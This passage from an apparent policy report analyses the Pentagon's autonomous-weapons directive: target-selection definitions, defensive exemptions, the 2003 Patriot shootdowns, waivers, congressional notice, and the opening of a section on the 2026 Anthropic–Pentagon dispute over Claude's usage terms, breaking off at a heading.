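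The list is open-ended, but a person must still choose which targets, or which specific target groups, the weapon will attack. The redesigned drone could fly itself to the search area, detect twelve vehicles, label three of them as launchers and show those three to a soldier. Once the soldier tapped one, the drone could time its attack and follow the vehicle if it drove off. The Congressional Research Service describes weapons of this kind as guided missiles that strike "human-identified targets". That wording is slightly too strict, because software may identify the targets as long as a person selects which ones to attack.

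The directive defines target selection as identifying a target "for engagement", so the operator's role is to decide that a particular vehicle will be attacked. A soldier who approves whatever appears on the screen makes that decision only formally. In a 2024 submission to the United Nations, the United States acknowledged that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve recommended strikes exercises little or no judgment. A weapon used this way would still fit the definition of semi-autonomous, though it might fail the directive's general standard on human judgment.

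### Specific target groups

The operator can select a specific target group instead of picking targets one at a time. The glossary defines this as a discrete group, such as "a particular formation of enemy tanks", a particular flight of aircraft or a particular flotilla. A general class of targets does not count, nor does a specific type, such as one model of tank.

The 2012 version used the term without defining it. Scharre recalls that the omission caused considerable confusion, and he considers the new definition the most significant clarification in the 2023 text because it bears directly on what counts as an autonomous weapon. Under the old wording, a program office could have argued that "all enemy tanks in this valley" was a specific group. That argument is now very hard to make, though "the nine tanks that our aircraft photographed at the bridge" would still qualify.

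Horowitz gave ChinaTalk an example of a weapon that is autonomous rather than semi-autonomous. A loitering munition, a drone that carries a warhead and searches or waits before attacking, flies to an area and turns on its seeker. An image classifier then checks one object after another until it finds a Russian tank, which the munition destroys. The weapon is autonomous because the operator has chosen only a type of target and a place to look.

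### Fire and forget

Some munitions find their target only after they have left the operator's control. The directive still counts these "lock-on-after-launch" weapons as semi-autonomous if the crew follows certain tactics and procedures. These must "maximize the probability" that, when the seeker turns on, the only targets in its acquisition basket (the area it can cover) are the ones the operator selected.

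The missile may be unable to tell the intended ship from another ship of the same size. The crew compensates by firing at a time and from a direction that should leave only the intended ship in the area the missile's seeker searches. The directive sets no minimum probability that this will work. Whether such a missile is semi-autonomous therefore depends partly on what its crew knows about the target's surroundings, and can't be determined by inspecting the missile alone.

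### The formation that scatters

Noah Tan describes a harder case in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in Just Security in July 2026. A brigade launches a drone swarm against a particular tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have split up and taken cover. May the drones now search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation?

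A lawyer for the brigade could argue that the swarm remains semi-autonomous. The definition requires an operator to have selected the targets, and an operator did so when the formation was clearly a discrete group. The tanks are still the same ones after driving apart, and nothing in the glossary requires the members of a group to stay close together. The directive also allows software to find, track and identify them, so on this reading the drones are looking for targets that a person has already chosen.

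The opposing argument is that the drones would in practice attack any tank in the area, and "any tank" is a class of targets. Image-recognition software may distinguish a tank from a truck, but it probably cannot distinguish a tank that was in the formation from one that was not. A boundary around the search area does not make the drones semi-autonomous, because the directive requires limits on area for autonomous weapons too. The brigade can't rely on the fire-and-forget rule either. A tank moving at 30 kilometers an hour covers 10 kilometers in 20 minutes, so the formation could be spread over more than 300 square kilometers, and no launch procedure could give much confidence that only the selected tanks were in that area.

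Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) reports a distinction from the UN talks on autonomous weapons between a machine matching an object against a stored profile and a machine recognizing an intended target. This distinction helps to separate the two readings. If a surveillance drone has followed each tank from the formation to its hiding place and passed the positions to the swarm, the swarm is attacking intended targets, and the first argument is convincing. If everyone lost sight of the tanks, the second argument is better, because the swarm can only match a profile and is working as an autonomous weapon.

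Tan leaves the classification open. He writes that such a search would arguably break the chain of human judgment behind the original choice of target. If the drones then attacked unlawfully, it would be unclear whether the commander who approved the original target was responsible. He wants the Pentagon to say how narrowly an operator must define a specific target group.

The directive has the Pentagon classify a weapon by its intended use, before formal development and before fielding, so one unexpected event on a mission does not change its category. But tank crews often disperse when they expect an attack, so the designers must decide in advance what the swarm does when it reaches an empty field. Under the directive's general rule, a weapon that cannot keep to its commander's limits must stop or get input from its operator. A swarm that stops or sends pictures back for a new decision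 is semi-autonomous. If its designers program it to hunt for tanks instead, they have given it an autonomous mode, and it needs both senior reviews.

Diplomats at the UN talks are negotiating a similar boundary, and Sari's *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) tracks the wording of their draft. In March 2026 the draft excluded a weapon when the people behind the attack choose "the specific target(s)". By June the exclusion covered a "specific target or group of targets", which is closer to the Pentagon's approach, so the draft would raise the same question about the scattered tanks.

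### Four real munitions

The AGM-88 HARM is a US missile that homes in on radar signals. Horowitz told ChinaTalk that a pilot fires such a missile believing that an enemy radar is a legitimate target. After flying a certain distance, the missile turns on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it, with no human supervision after launch. He adds that the radar might be on top of a school or a hospital. The missile is still semi-autonomous, because the pilot had a particular radar in mind. Sari agrees that a missile used this way only refines its point of impact on a target someone has already selected.

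The Harpy homes in on radar signals too, but its operators choose only an area and a library of signals. The library describes types of radar, which are not specific target groups, so the Harpy is an autonomous weapon system. Sari also finds that it genuinely selects targets. Because the Harpy attacks with a warhead and does not defend a base or vessel, none of the directive's exemptions would cover it if the Pentagon wanted to field it.

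The two weapons do much the same thing in their last seconds of flight, but they belong to different categories because of how much the crew knew and decided before launch. Sari points out that the boundary is gradual, because a homing missile begins to resemble the Harpy if the crew widens the release conditions to let it attack any target of a certain class within a search area.

AeroVironment's Switchblade 600, a loitering munition, is an easier case. According to Just Security, earlier versions could pursue a selected target even after losing their data link. Human operators controlled the weapon until its final dive. The directive lists homing in on a selected target as a permitted function, so a Switchblade used this way is semi-autonomous.

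The Altius 600 and 700, made by the defense company Anduril, are harder to classify. Using Anduril's Lattice software, they can recognize and track targets and coordinate attacks as a group. Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an "operator on the loop", which would make it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, able to attack by itself while a person watches. But in a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive said that once the drone has found a potential target, the operator must make the final decision on whether to attack. Tan concludes that militaries reportedly operate a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one. That conclusion rests on a company's account of its own product, which is fairly weak evidence of what crews do in combat. If the account is right, the need for operator approval alone makes the Altius semi-autonomous.

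### "Can" and "intended to"

The Altius shows a mismatch between the two definitions. The directive defines an autonomous weapon by its capability, as one that "can" select and engage targets by itself, but defines a semi-autonomous weapon by its purpose, as one "intended to only" engage what an operator has selected. One weapon could therefore meet both definitions.

US officials have described homing missiles in terms that fit both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The 2024 US submission lists lock-on-after-launch weapons among those that "can select and engage targets", which is how the directive defines autonomous weapons, but the directive's glossary classes them as semi-autonomous. According to a 2025 US paper quoted by Sari, they are semi-autonomous because the operator generally fires when expecting the missile to lock on to the intended target.

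Where the definitions overlap, a weapon's category depends on how the military intends to use it. Under paragraph 1.2.d.(1), a weapon does not qualify for the exemption from senior review if it has a mode in which it is "intended to function" autonomously, and one step in the flow chart is whether the military will use the weapon only as a semi-autonomous one. An ability to attack autonomously does not trigger a senior review if the military does not plan to use it. A weapon can therefore change category without any change to its airframe, warhead or sensors.

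Engineers can cause the change by adding autonomous functions in a software update, as Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department’s Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, notes. Crews can also cause it by following a different procedure:

| Weapon | Category in the use described above | A change that would move it across the line |
|---|---|---|
| HARM | Semi-autonomous | Pilots fire it into an area without a particular radar in mind |
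| Switchblade 600 | Semi-autonomous | New software lets it pick another vehicle if it loses the first |
| Altius | Semi-autonomous, reportedly | Crews switch off or bypass the consent step |
| Harpy | Autonomous | The makers remove the autonomous mode and an operator picks each radar |

Because a weapon's classification depends on how it is used, it is also hard for outsiders to determine. The Turkish Kargu-2 drone, for example, could fit either of two accounts of its use in Libya in 2020. A UN panel of experts reported that forces there had used it against retreating fighters without a data link between operator and weapon, and some analysts concluded that it had acted as a fully autonomous weapon. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes.

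### What commanders may not do

If the procedures for using a weapon can change its category, a commander could turn a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one with an order. Paragraph 2.12.c restricts this by requiring combatant commanders, the senior officers who direct US forces in a region or a type of mission, to ensure that nobody uses or modifies a weapon in a way that takes it outside the exempt categories "without specific approval" from the senior reviewers.

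The prohibition covers how a weapon is used as well as how it is modified, so it applies even if nobody changes the software. A commander could not tell Altius crews to stop confirming targets during an offensive, or send the tank swarm to destroy whatever armor it found in the next valley. Paragraph 2.12.a also requires commanders to use each weapon consistently with its testing, its operators' training and its approval as autonomous or semi-autonomous.

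The rule will be hardest to follow when the enemy jams the radio link. The operator can then no longer give consent, but the weapon may be able to continue alone. Paragraph 2.12.c makes no exception for this, and a commander who wants to use the weapon anyway must seek approval from Washington. But the paragraph provides for no inspections or penalties and leaves enforcement to the commanders who may want to use the weapon. Some violations would also be hard to prove, because whether a pilot fired at a particular radar or merely hoped to find one depends on what the pilot knew at the time.

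### Drones that lose their radio link

The 2012 Department of Defense directive had a rule for jamming. Designers had to ensure that if a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform lost communications, it would not select and attack targets that an authorized operator had not already selected. The 2023 directive does not contain this rule. Scharre does not comment on the deletion in his notes, which cover only the changes he thought most significant.

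Even after the deletion, a drone designed to choose new targets when its link fails has an autonomous mode and needs senior review, so the services cannot call it semi-autonomous. Under the 2012 rule, a drone that lost contact could continue toward a target the operator had already selected, and it still can.

Horowitz describes "last-mile autonomy" in Ukraine, where some drones can finish an attack if jamming cuts the link in the final kilometer. Under the directive's definitions, such a drone is semi-autonomous if it continues toward the tank its pilot chose, but autonomous if it may switch to any other vehicle in its target library. The drones in Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, a June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia, were probably semi-autonomous. According to Tan, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, and the drones could then correct their flight paths,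 prioritize targets and detonate even without a signal.

The Pentagon's 2023 directive dropped a rule about how a weapon must fail. The old rule required engineers to build in a safeguard, whatever the drone's intended use. The exemption now depends on intended use, but a software fault can make a drone attack a new target that no one intended it to attack. The general rules on testing and on stopping an engagement still cover part of this problem, and the glossary counts jamming and degraded communications as causes of failure. But those rules require a level of confidence, which is less definite than a ban on one particular behavior and gives testers less to check.

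Under the old rule, a semi-autonomous drone without the safeguard also needed approval from the senior officials, because it fell outside the exempt category. Under the 2023 text, a weapon with only semi-autonomous modes never needs their approval. The drafters may have thought the rule redundant once they had defined specific target groups and made clear that a single autonomous mode triggers review. It is largely redundant for a drone that works as designed.

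### The case for a functional definition

The Pentagon does not define autonomous weapons by their technology, such as the type of algorithm or a scale of machine intelligence. In its 2024 submission, the United States gives two reasons against doing so. Technical criteria can quickly become obsolete, and they draw attention to the machine, when the law of war deals with how people use a weapon and what they expect it to do. The submission compares the algorithm to a rocket engine, because the law is the same whether the engine burns solid or liquid fuel.

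The functional definition also has a practical advantage, since a broad test of capability could cover homing missiles that militaries have used for decades. Horowitz warns that it is hard to discuss limits on AI in weapons without accidentally including these munitions, which he considers more accurate than those they replaced and generally less dangerous to civilians. The definition also gives designers a reason to leave the choice of target to a person, because such weapons avoid two reviews.

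The service that wants a weapon also states how it intends to use it, and it has an incentive to under-classify the weapon. Adding a consent button to a drone that can otherwise operate on its own may be enough to avoid review by senior officials, even if operators have only two seconds to press it. Tan notes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. He also expects contractors to describe their products in whatever terms win contracts. Human Rights Watch criticized the lack of clarity about who decides whether a weapon needs review. This matters more when the decision depends on the stated plans of the office that would have to submit the weapon.

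Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande propose a stricter test in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026). They accept that the definition should be "functional, not physical", but would apply it to anything "capable of" selecting and engaging targets once activated, including software that directs weapons from elsewhere. Under that test the Altius would count as autonomous with or without its consent step. This would close the loophole, but many drones with a camera and recognition software might also qualify, so the officials would spend much of their time on weapons whose operators pick every target. The services would also have less reason to include a consent step if it no longer spared them a review.

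A smaller change would keep the test of intended use but treat technical barriers differently from procedural ones. If a drone cannot attack without a command from its operator, the semi-autonomous label is fairly secure. If only a manual or a software setting prevents it from attacking without that command, the label could become inaccurate under the pressure of combat, and senior officials have good reason to examine the weapon before that happens. The directive already requires program offices to document why a weapon is exempt, so they could also record which kind of barrier it has. That record is currently internal. The yearly reports to Congress cover only lethal autonomous weapons, so they need not include a weapon that its own service has classified as semi-autonomous.

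## Base defenses and urgent requests: exemptions and the waiver

Some weapons that can choose their own targets are exempt from the Department of Defense directive's senior reviews. Paragraphs 1.2.d.(2) to 1.2.d.(4) exempt certain defensive weapons and weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. For any other autonomous weapon, paragraph 4.2 lets the Deputy Secretary of Defense waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

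### An automatic gun at an airbase

Suppose an airbase has a radar-guided gun for shooting down drones. Normally a soldier picks each target. One night 40 drones approach together at 50 meters a second, and the radar detects them 5 kilometers away. The base has 100 seconds before they arrive, or 2.5 seconds per drone, so the soldier switches the gun to a mode in which it chooses targets and fires by itself.

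In that mode the gun is an autonomous weapon system, like the Phalanx when a ship's crew lets it fire automatically. Paragraph 1.2.d.(2) exempts such a gun from senior review only if it meets several conditions.

An operator must be able to supervise the gun and stop an engagement, but need not approve each shot. How well this safeguard works depends on the time available. A missile flying at 300 meters a second crosses the last 1,500 meters to a ship in five seconds. The crew of a Phalanx can switch the gun off if it behaves abnormally, but they can hardly check each target it selects.

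The gun may select only "materiel targets", the military's term for equipment as opposed to people. The 2012 version instead made an exception for "selecting humans as targets", and Scharre considers the substance unchanged. The gun can therefore fire at drones without the two reviews, but it would need both if the Air Force also wanted it to fire at attackers climbing the fence. Equipment with people inside may still qualify as a permitted target, because Scharre's examples include aircraft and vehicles, and the paragraph doesn't limit them to uncrewed ones. So a supervised gun that automatically fires at a truck speeding toward the gate could be exempt even though the truck has a driver.

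The gun must also provide "local defense" and intercept an attempted attack that is either time-critical or a saturation attack. The directive doesn't define these terms, but in ordinary military usage, a time-critical attack leaves very little time to respond, and a saturation attack involves more threats than a defender can handle one by one. The 40 drones fit both descriptions, but a single slow drone that circles outside the fence for an hour probably fits neither, and the soldier has plenty of time to select it.

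The word "intercept" means the gun is exempt only when it fires at incoming threats. An automatic weapon that flew 30 kilometers to destroy the trucks that had launched the drones would be attacking, so it would need both reviews. An office that relied only on the directive's flow chart could miss part of this limit, because the chart's question about defensive weapons omits the word "local".

Finally, the gun must protect either an installation with personnel or a ship, vehicle, or other platform with people on board. The airbase qualifies, but a remote storage site where nobody works would not.

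A gun that meets all these conditions still has to pass the normal approval process for new weapons, including realistic testing and a legal review. If a commander wanted to mount the gun on a vehicle and send it forward to destroy enemy equipment automatically, paragraph 2.12.c would require senior approval.

Human Rights Watch concedes that an exception for defense against equipment may be legitimate. However, its review mistakenly calls the exempt weapons semi-autonomous. No operator selects their targets, so the exemption permits more than the review suggests.

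### What the Pentagon added in 2023

The Department of Defense exempted a narrower group of supervised weapons in 2012. The 2023 exemptions can apply even when no one is next to the weapon or on board the vehicle it protects.

| Use of the weapon | 2012 version | 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised defense of a base with people on it | Exempt for static, local defense | Also exempt if the weapon is elsewhere and connected by a network |
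| Supervised defense of a crewed ship or vehicle | Exempt if the weapon is on board | Exempt on board or through a network |
| Supervised defense of an uncrewed ship or vehicle | Senior review | Exempt |
| Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment | Exempt | Exempt |

Scharre reads the 2012 version as requiring supervised weapons to be in the same place as people, who could physically shut them down after a malfunction. Under the 2023 text, the airbase's gun could stand on a hill 15 kilometers away with nobody beside it. It could then hit drones earlier, and soldiers would not have to sit next to something the enemy wants to destroy. But the operator would depend on a communications link that a competent enemy would try to jam during the attack.

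Under the directive's glossary, operators of an operator-supervised weapon must be able to intervene "in the event of a weapon system failure", and failure includes jamming and degraded communications. A remote gun that keeps firing after its link drops, and that no one can stop another way, arguably doesn't count as operator-supervised and would need senior review. This isn't explicit in the directive, so a program office could read the definitions more leniently.

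Paragraph 1.2.d.(3), which is new, exempts supervised weapons that target equipment to defend "operationally deployed" uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Scharre gives the example of Aegis, the combat system on many US Navy ships. The Navy could now put Aegis on an uncrewed vessel without any special approval, whereas the 2012 version required senior officials to approve it.

This paragraph omits the conditions about local defense and time-critical or saturation attacks. Scharre notes the omission but does not explain it. Without those conditions, a supervised gun on an uncrewed ship might be exempt even if it fired at a boat that had been approaching for half an hour, which would give an operator plenty of time to decide. The usual argument for automatic defense is that people react too slowly to save the lives of those under attack. That argument is weakest here, because nobody is on board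 and there may be no hurry, yet this exemption is the broadest. The Navy could reply that one operator may have to look after several ships. That would be a reason to let a gun react to sudden attacks, but hardly a reason to drop the condition about time-critical or saturation attacks.

### Jammers and other non-lethal weapons

The airbase could install a jammer instead of a gun, to detect drones and cut the radio links to their pilots. Paragraph 1.2.d.(4) exempts autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, provided they follow the Pentagon's separate policy on non-lethal weapons. The 2012 version gave "some forms of electronic attack" as an example.

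The exemption does not require a supervisor or a defensive purpose. An aircraft could carry an automatic jammer into enemy territory and use it against any radar it found. The exemption presumably exists because interfering with a radio or radar does less harm than an explosion, and someone can usually end the interference by switching off the transmitter.

These weapons can still cause physical harm. A jammed drone may fall on a road, and a jammer that blocks satellite navigation may affect passing airliners. The directive sorts these weapons by the kind of force they apply but does not define "non-kinetic". Without a definition, a microwave weapon that burns out a drone's circuits is harder to classify than a jammer, because the damage is permanent and the drone will crash.

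### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The record of Patriot, the US Army's main defense against aircraft and ballistic missiles, complicates the argument that senior officials can spend their time on other weapons because exempt ones are generally safe. Scharre says Patriot and Aegis have several modes of operation, some more autonomous than others. In their automatic modes, the systems don't qualify for the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons, but they can still qualify for the defensive one.

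During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, one destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April, another destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot.

In 2004, the British Ministry of Defence published the findings of its inquiry into the loss of the Tornado. Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's electronic request for identification got no reply, probably because of a fault on the aircraft. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The inquiry criticized the software's classification criteria, which were broad enough to fit many kinds of missile, and the crew's training, which had put too little emphasis on false alarms.

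A person decided to fire at the Tornado, so this is not a case of a weapon killing people while choosing its own targets. It is still relevant to the exemption because the crew accepted the machine's mistake even though they had to approve the attack. A supervisor of an automatic mode has a smaller role, since the weapon will fire unless someone notices the mistake and intervenes.

In January 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's performance in the war. It judged the system a substantial success against Iraqi ballistic missiles. But it found that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more involvement and control. The task force also noted that about 60 Patriot units had operated amid some 41,000 coalition flights.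 Patriot radars may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error could kill someone.

The exemption's rule against targeting people would not have protected the three men in these aircraft, because both aircraft were "materiel". A defensive weapon may also stay switched on for weeks in crowded airspace, while an attack drone flies a single mission against a chosen area. The defensive weapon therefore needs a far lower error rate for each object it detects to cause the same number of accidents.

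Some Patriot batteries in Iraq might not have met the conditions for exemption. A battery that protects an airbase provides static defense of an installation, but some batteries moved forward with the advancing army. In 2012 the exemption for mobile platforms covered only weapons on board those platforms. The 2023 directive added networked defense, which makes it easier to argue that a battery protecting a column of crewed vehicles is exempt.

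Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's rules on testing, clear interfaces and training, which address several of the causes in the British inquiry. However, only the senior review specifically covers how a weapon's design and planned use account for risks to non-targets, and exempt weapons don't go through that review. The exemption is easier to justify by necessity than by low risk, since a base attacked by 40 drones or a salvo of missiles may have no practical alternative to automatic fire.

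### The 2026 counter-drone memo

In autumn 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tried to speed up the approval of counter-drone weapons (Vincent 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). The "directive" in that headline is a five-page memo, separate from the 2023 directive on autonomous weapons. Hegseth dated the memo 28 September, and the Pentagon released it on 2 October.

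The memo tells officials to treat delay as an operational risk. *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026), which reproduces the department's summary, gives the main instructions:

- Lawyers should generally finish reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information.
- The services should not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.
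- Officials should use interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when tests support a low or manageable risk.
- Anyone who denies a request to use a counter-drone system must explain why in writing to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force.
- If an official has not acted within 30 days, the requester notifies the Secretary's office.

Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance dated 5 November. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that it removed references to a deputy general counsel for a group of drone programs. The services must still complete legal reviews, but they now send them to the General Counsel's office through the task force's legal adviser.

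Neither the department's summary nor Vincent's articles mention Directive 3000.09 or suggest that the memo changed the directive's exemptions. A counter-drone gun that needed senior review in August 2026 presumably still needs it. According to the summary, the memo leaves existing policies on the operational use of counter-drone systems unchanged.

The memo still affects the exempt weapons. They skip the senior review, so the legal and safety reviews that Hegseth wants to shorten are among the main checks left. Ten days may be plenty for a jammer that lawyers have already studied, but it is a short time to examine a new automatic gun for use near a US city, where passenger aircraft may be closer and more numerous than they were over Iraq. The directive's testing rules reduce this concern, and the published instructions do not remove those rules.

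The memo could also put pressure on the senior reviewers. An interceptor that hunts drones without human supervision would need senior review, and it is unclear from the summary whether the 30-day rule would apply to the three officials who conduct that review.

### A wartime request for an unreviewed weapon

Suppose the United States is at war in the western Pacific. The admiral who commands US forces there learns that a company has 200 finished sea drones. Each can search a stretch of ocean for two days and attack any ship that matches a stored profile of an enemy warship. Pentagon officials have never reviewed them, and none of the exemptions applies, because the drones are autonomous, lethal and meant for attack. The admiral wants them within three weeks.

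Under paragraph 4.2, only the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs or one of three under secretaries (Policy, Acquisition and Sustainment, or Research and Engineering) may apply for a waiver, so the admiral cannot apply directly. Under another paragraph, combatant commanders must report their needs through the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, so the admiral's request would probably reach the Vice Chairman that way. If the Vice Chairman agrees to apply, the Deputy Secretary of Defense decides whether to grant the waiver.

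The 2012 directive said that the two under secretaries "and" the Chairman may request a waiver. The 2023 directive changed "and" to "or", and Scharre concludes that, at least in theory, any one of them can now ask without the others' agreement. In a normal senior review, any of three officials can stop the sea drones. With a waiver, one official can make the request and the Deputy Secretary alone can approve it, even if another reviewer would have refused. The waiver paragraph does not prevent an official from requesting a waiver after a weapon has failed its review.

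The 2012 version also required an "urgent military operational need", which the 2023 directive shortened to "urgent military need". Read literally, the new phrase covers more, such as a rush to build up stocks before a war, though the change may be only stylistic. Neither version defines urgency or requires the officials to show that no reviewed weapon would meet the need.

Paragraph 4.2 sets no time limit on a waiver. If the Deputy Secretary does not add one, the sea drones could stay in service after the war without ever being reviewed. Paragraph 4.1.b requires senior review when a weapon that has not passed it is modified, so a substantial software update could still require the three officials to review the drones, unless the waiver also covered the update. The directive does not require the Pentagon to publish the waiver or its reasons.

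### What a waiver removes and what remains

Scharre calls the waiver "an escape clause from the approval process entirely". It covers the requirements in Section 4 and paragraph 1.2.c, which set out the two approvals and list what officials must verify. The directive's other duties remain in force.

| Requirement for the sea drones | Location in the directive | After a waiver |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by three officials before formal development and before fielding | 1.2.c and Section 4 | Gone |
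| Officials' verification of the seven criteria at each review | Section 4 | Gone |
| Design that allows appropriate human judgment and limits time and area | 1.2.a | Remains |
| Consistency with the AI principles | 1.2.b and 1.2.f | Remains |
| Legal review | 2.9.c | Remains |
| Certification that operators have suitable training | 2.9.b | Remains |
| Realistic testing | Section 3 | Remains |
| Use in accordance with the law of war | 1.2.b and 2.12.b | Remains |

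The 2012 directive let officials waive the requirements of the senior review "with the exception of the requirement for a legal review". The 2023 directive dropped those words. Someone who read only paragraph 4.2 might conclude that the Deputy Secretary can now waive the legal review too, since Section 4 includes one at both stages.

Paragraph 2.9.c separately requires the military departments to conduct legal reviews when they intend to buy or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. Those reviews must cover all applicable domestic and international law, especially the law of war. The paragraph refers to other Pentagon directives that a waiver under this one cannot change, so the Navy's lawyers would still have to examine the sea drones.

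A waiver may weaken the role of the Pentagon's top lawyer, the General Counsel. Section 4 requires the Navy to complete the review in coordination with the General Counsel, and paragraph 2.6 has the General Counsel coordinate on weapons submitted for senior approval. A weapon with a waiver no longer goes through that process. The office would still have a role, because its charter (Department of Defense, 2021) makes it responsible for guidance and coordination on significant legal issues in weapons reviews, including those about autonomy. But the directive would no longer clearly require its involvement with these drones. Paragraph 2.9.c also sets no deadline for the lawyers to finish. The requirement to complete the review before fielding would have to come from the other directives.

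The testing rules in Section 3 apply "regardless of the acquisition pathway", a phrase that Scharre identifies as new in 2023, and they contain no exception for emergencies. The admiral wants the drones in three weeks, but rigorous testing against an enemy's likely countermeasures usually takes much longer. The Navy would have to decide the minimum amount of testing that still counts as rigorous.

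In a normal review, the senior officials would check that decision before the drones went to sea. After a waiver, the Navy must still meet the standards, but the directive no longer requires the senior officials' review, which is the main outside check on whether it has done so. The independent testing office can still evaluate weapons under its oversight, but the directive gives it no power to block them.

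### The loophole criticism

Human Rights Watch lists the waiver among the "significant loopholes" that the Pentagon kept from 2012, and recommends limiting its use. The group worries most about weapons that target people. The directive permits them if they pass senior review, but the Deputy Secretary can waive that review. A weapon that chooses human targets by itself could therefore reach the battlefield in an emergency without approval from any of the three officials.

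That reading of the text is correct, but the organization describes the procedure loosely. It writes that specific high-level officials can waive the review in certain circumstances, "such as" urgent military need. Four officials can request a waiver, but only one can grant it, and urgent need is the only permitted ground. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, which produced the review of the directive with Human Rights Watch, makes the waiver sound too strict in its own summary, which says a weapon must meet requirements such as testing before it can get one. Paragraph 4.2 attaches no such condition, though the testing duty applies anyway.

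One argument for the waiver is that any rules for buying weapons need an emergency path. An enemy may introduce something that existing weapons cannot stop, and an approval process with no deadline could then lead to more deaths than it prevents. The Pentagon has applied the same reasoning to its purchases in general. In a separate directive on commanders' urgent needs, the Department of Defense (2012) described its "highest priority" as giving forces in conflict the capabilities they urgently need against unforeseen threats.

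This is a good argument for having a waiver, but not for making it so open-ended. The general process for urgent needs begins by validating the need, while Paragraph 4.2 has no comparable step beyond the request itself. Emergencies also end, so a waiver could expire after six months unless the three officials had reviewed the weapon by then. The admiral would still get the sea drones in time, and the officials would review them with evidence from real use. Hegseth's counter-drone memo encourages time-limited approvals, which suggests that the Pentagon does not consider them unworkable.

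### Notice to Congress

Congress has made waivers less secret, but has not limited how long they can last or the grounds for issuing them. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* (archived in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies) requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the congressional defense committees in writing within 30 days after the Pentagon issues a waiver. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon or technology, and state how long the waiver is likely to last.

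The provision is law, and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) lists it as part of Public Law 119-60. It adds section 130g to title 10 of the US Code, which governs the armed forces. Unlike the requirement for yearly reports, it has no expiry date. It also applies to "any successor directive", so the Pentagon cannot avoid it by reissuing the directive under another number.

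Paragraph 4.2 does not require the Deputy Secretary to consider when a waiver should end, but someone must now tell Congress in writing how long it is expected to last. That requirement may lead officials to consider an end date. The law does not limit the expected duration, however, and the Pentagon can keep the waiver in place after the stated date.

Because the notice comes after the decision, the admiral could receive the sea drones and use all 200 before the committees learned of the waiver. The committees could then question officials or restrict funding for more drones, but this provision gives them no power to block a waiver in advance. Like the yearly reports, the notice must be unclassified apart from an optional annex, and the law does not require anyone to publish it.

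No waiver was publicly known as of early December 2026. Breaking Defense reported an absence of reviews, which earlier waivers might explain. The notification rule took effect too late to show whether they do, but the yearly reports to Congress might.

The notification rule does not cover exemptions. If a program office concludes that its automatic gun is a supervised defensive weapon, it does not have to notify Congress under section 130g, even if that conclusion depends on a broad reading of "local defense".

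## The 2026 dispute over Claude: foundation models

A foundation model is a large AI model that people can adapt to many tasks. Claude, from the American company Anthropic, can summarize a report, write software or describe a photograph, and could in principle help a weapon choose its target. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude without limits, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. The directive never mentions foundation models, and most of the dispute concerned matters it does not regulate.

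### The "any lawful use" policy

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives a mostly undisputed history of the relationship in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through Anthropic's partner companies. Anthropic's terms for this work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked the model to do and had no technical means of enforcing these prohibitions.

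The Pentagon accepted the terms at first. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial AI models to the department's staff. The Pentagon now wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

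On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth turned this demand into general policy. In his AI strategy memo (Department of War, 2026), he called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the acquisition office 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also asked for the newest models to reach the troops within 30 days of public release.

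The directive is internal policy, so an officer who fielded an autonomous weapon without senior review would break the directive but not necessarily any law. A vendor whose contract requires only that use be "lawful" therefore can't use the contract to insist on the review.

The January memo also creates a "Barrier Removal Board", which meets monthly and can waive requirements that do not come from statute. The directive is not statute, but the memo does not mention it, and the directive lets only the Deputy Secretary waive the senior review. An office in a hurry could still argue that the board may waive the directive's testing rules, which apply even when the Deputy Secretary waives the review.

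### Anthropic's refusal

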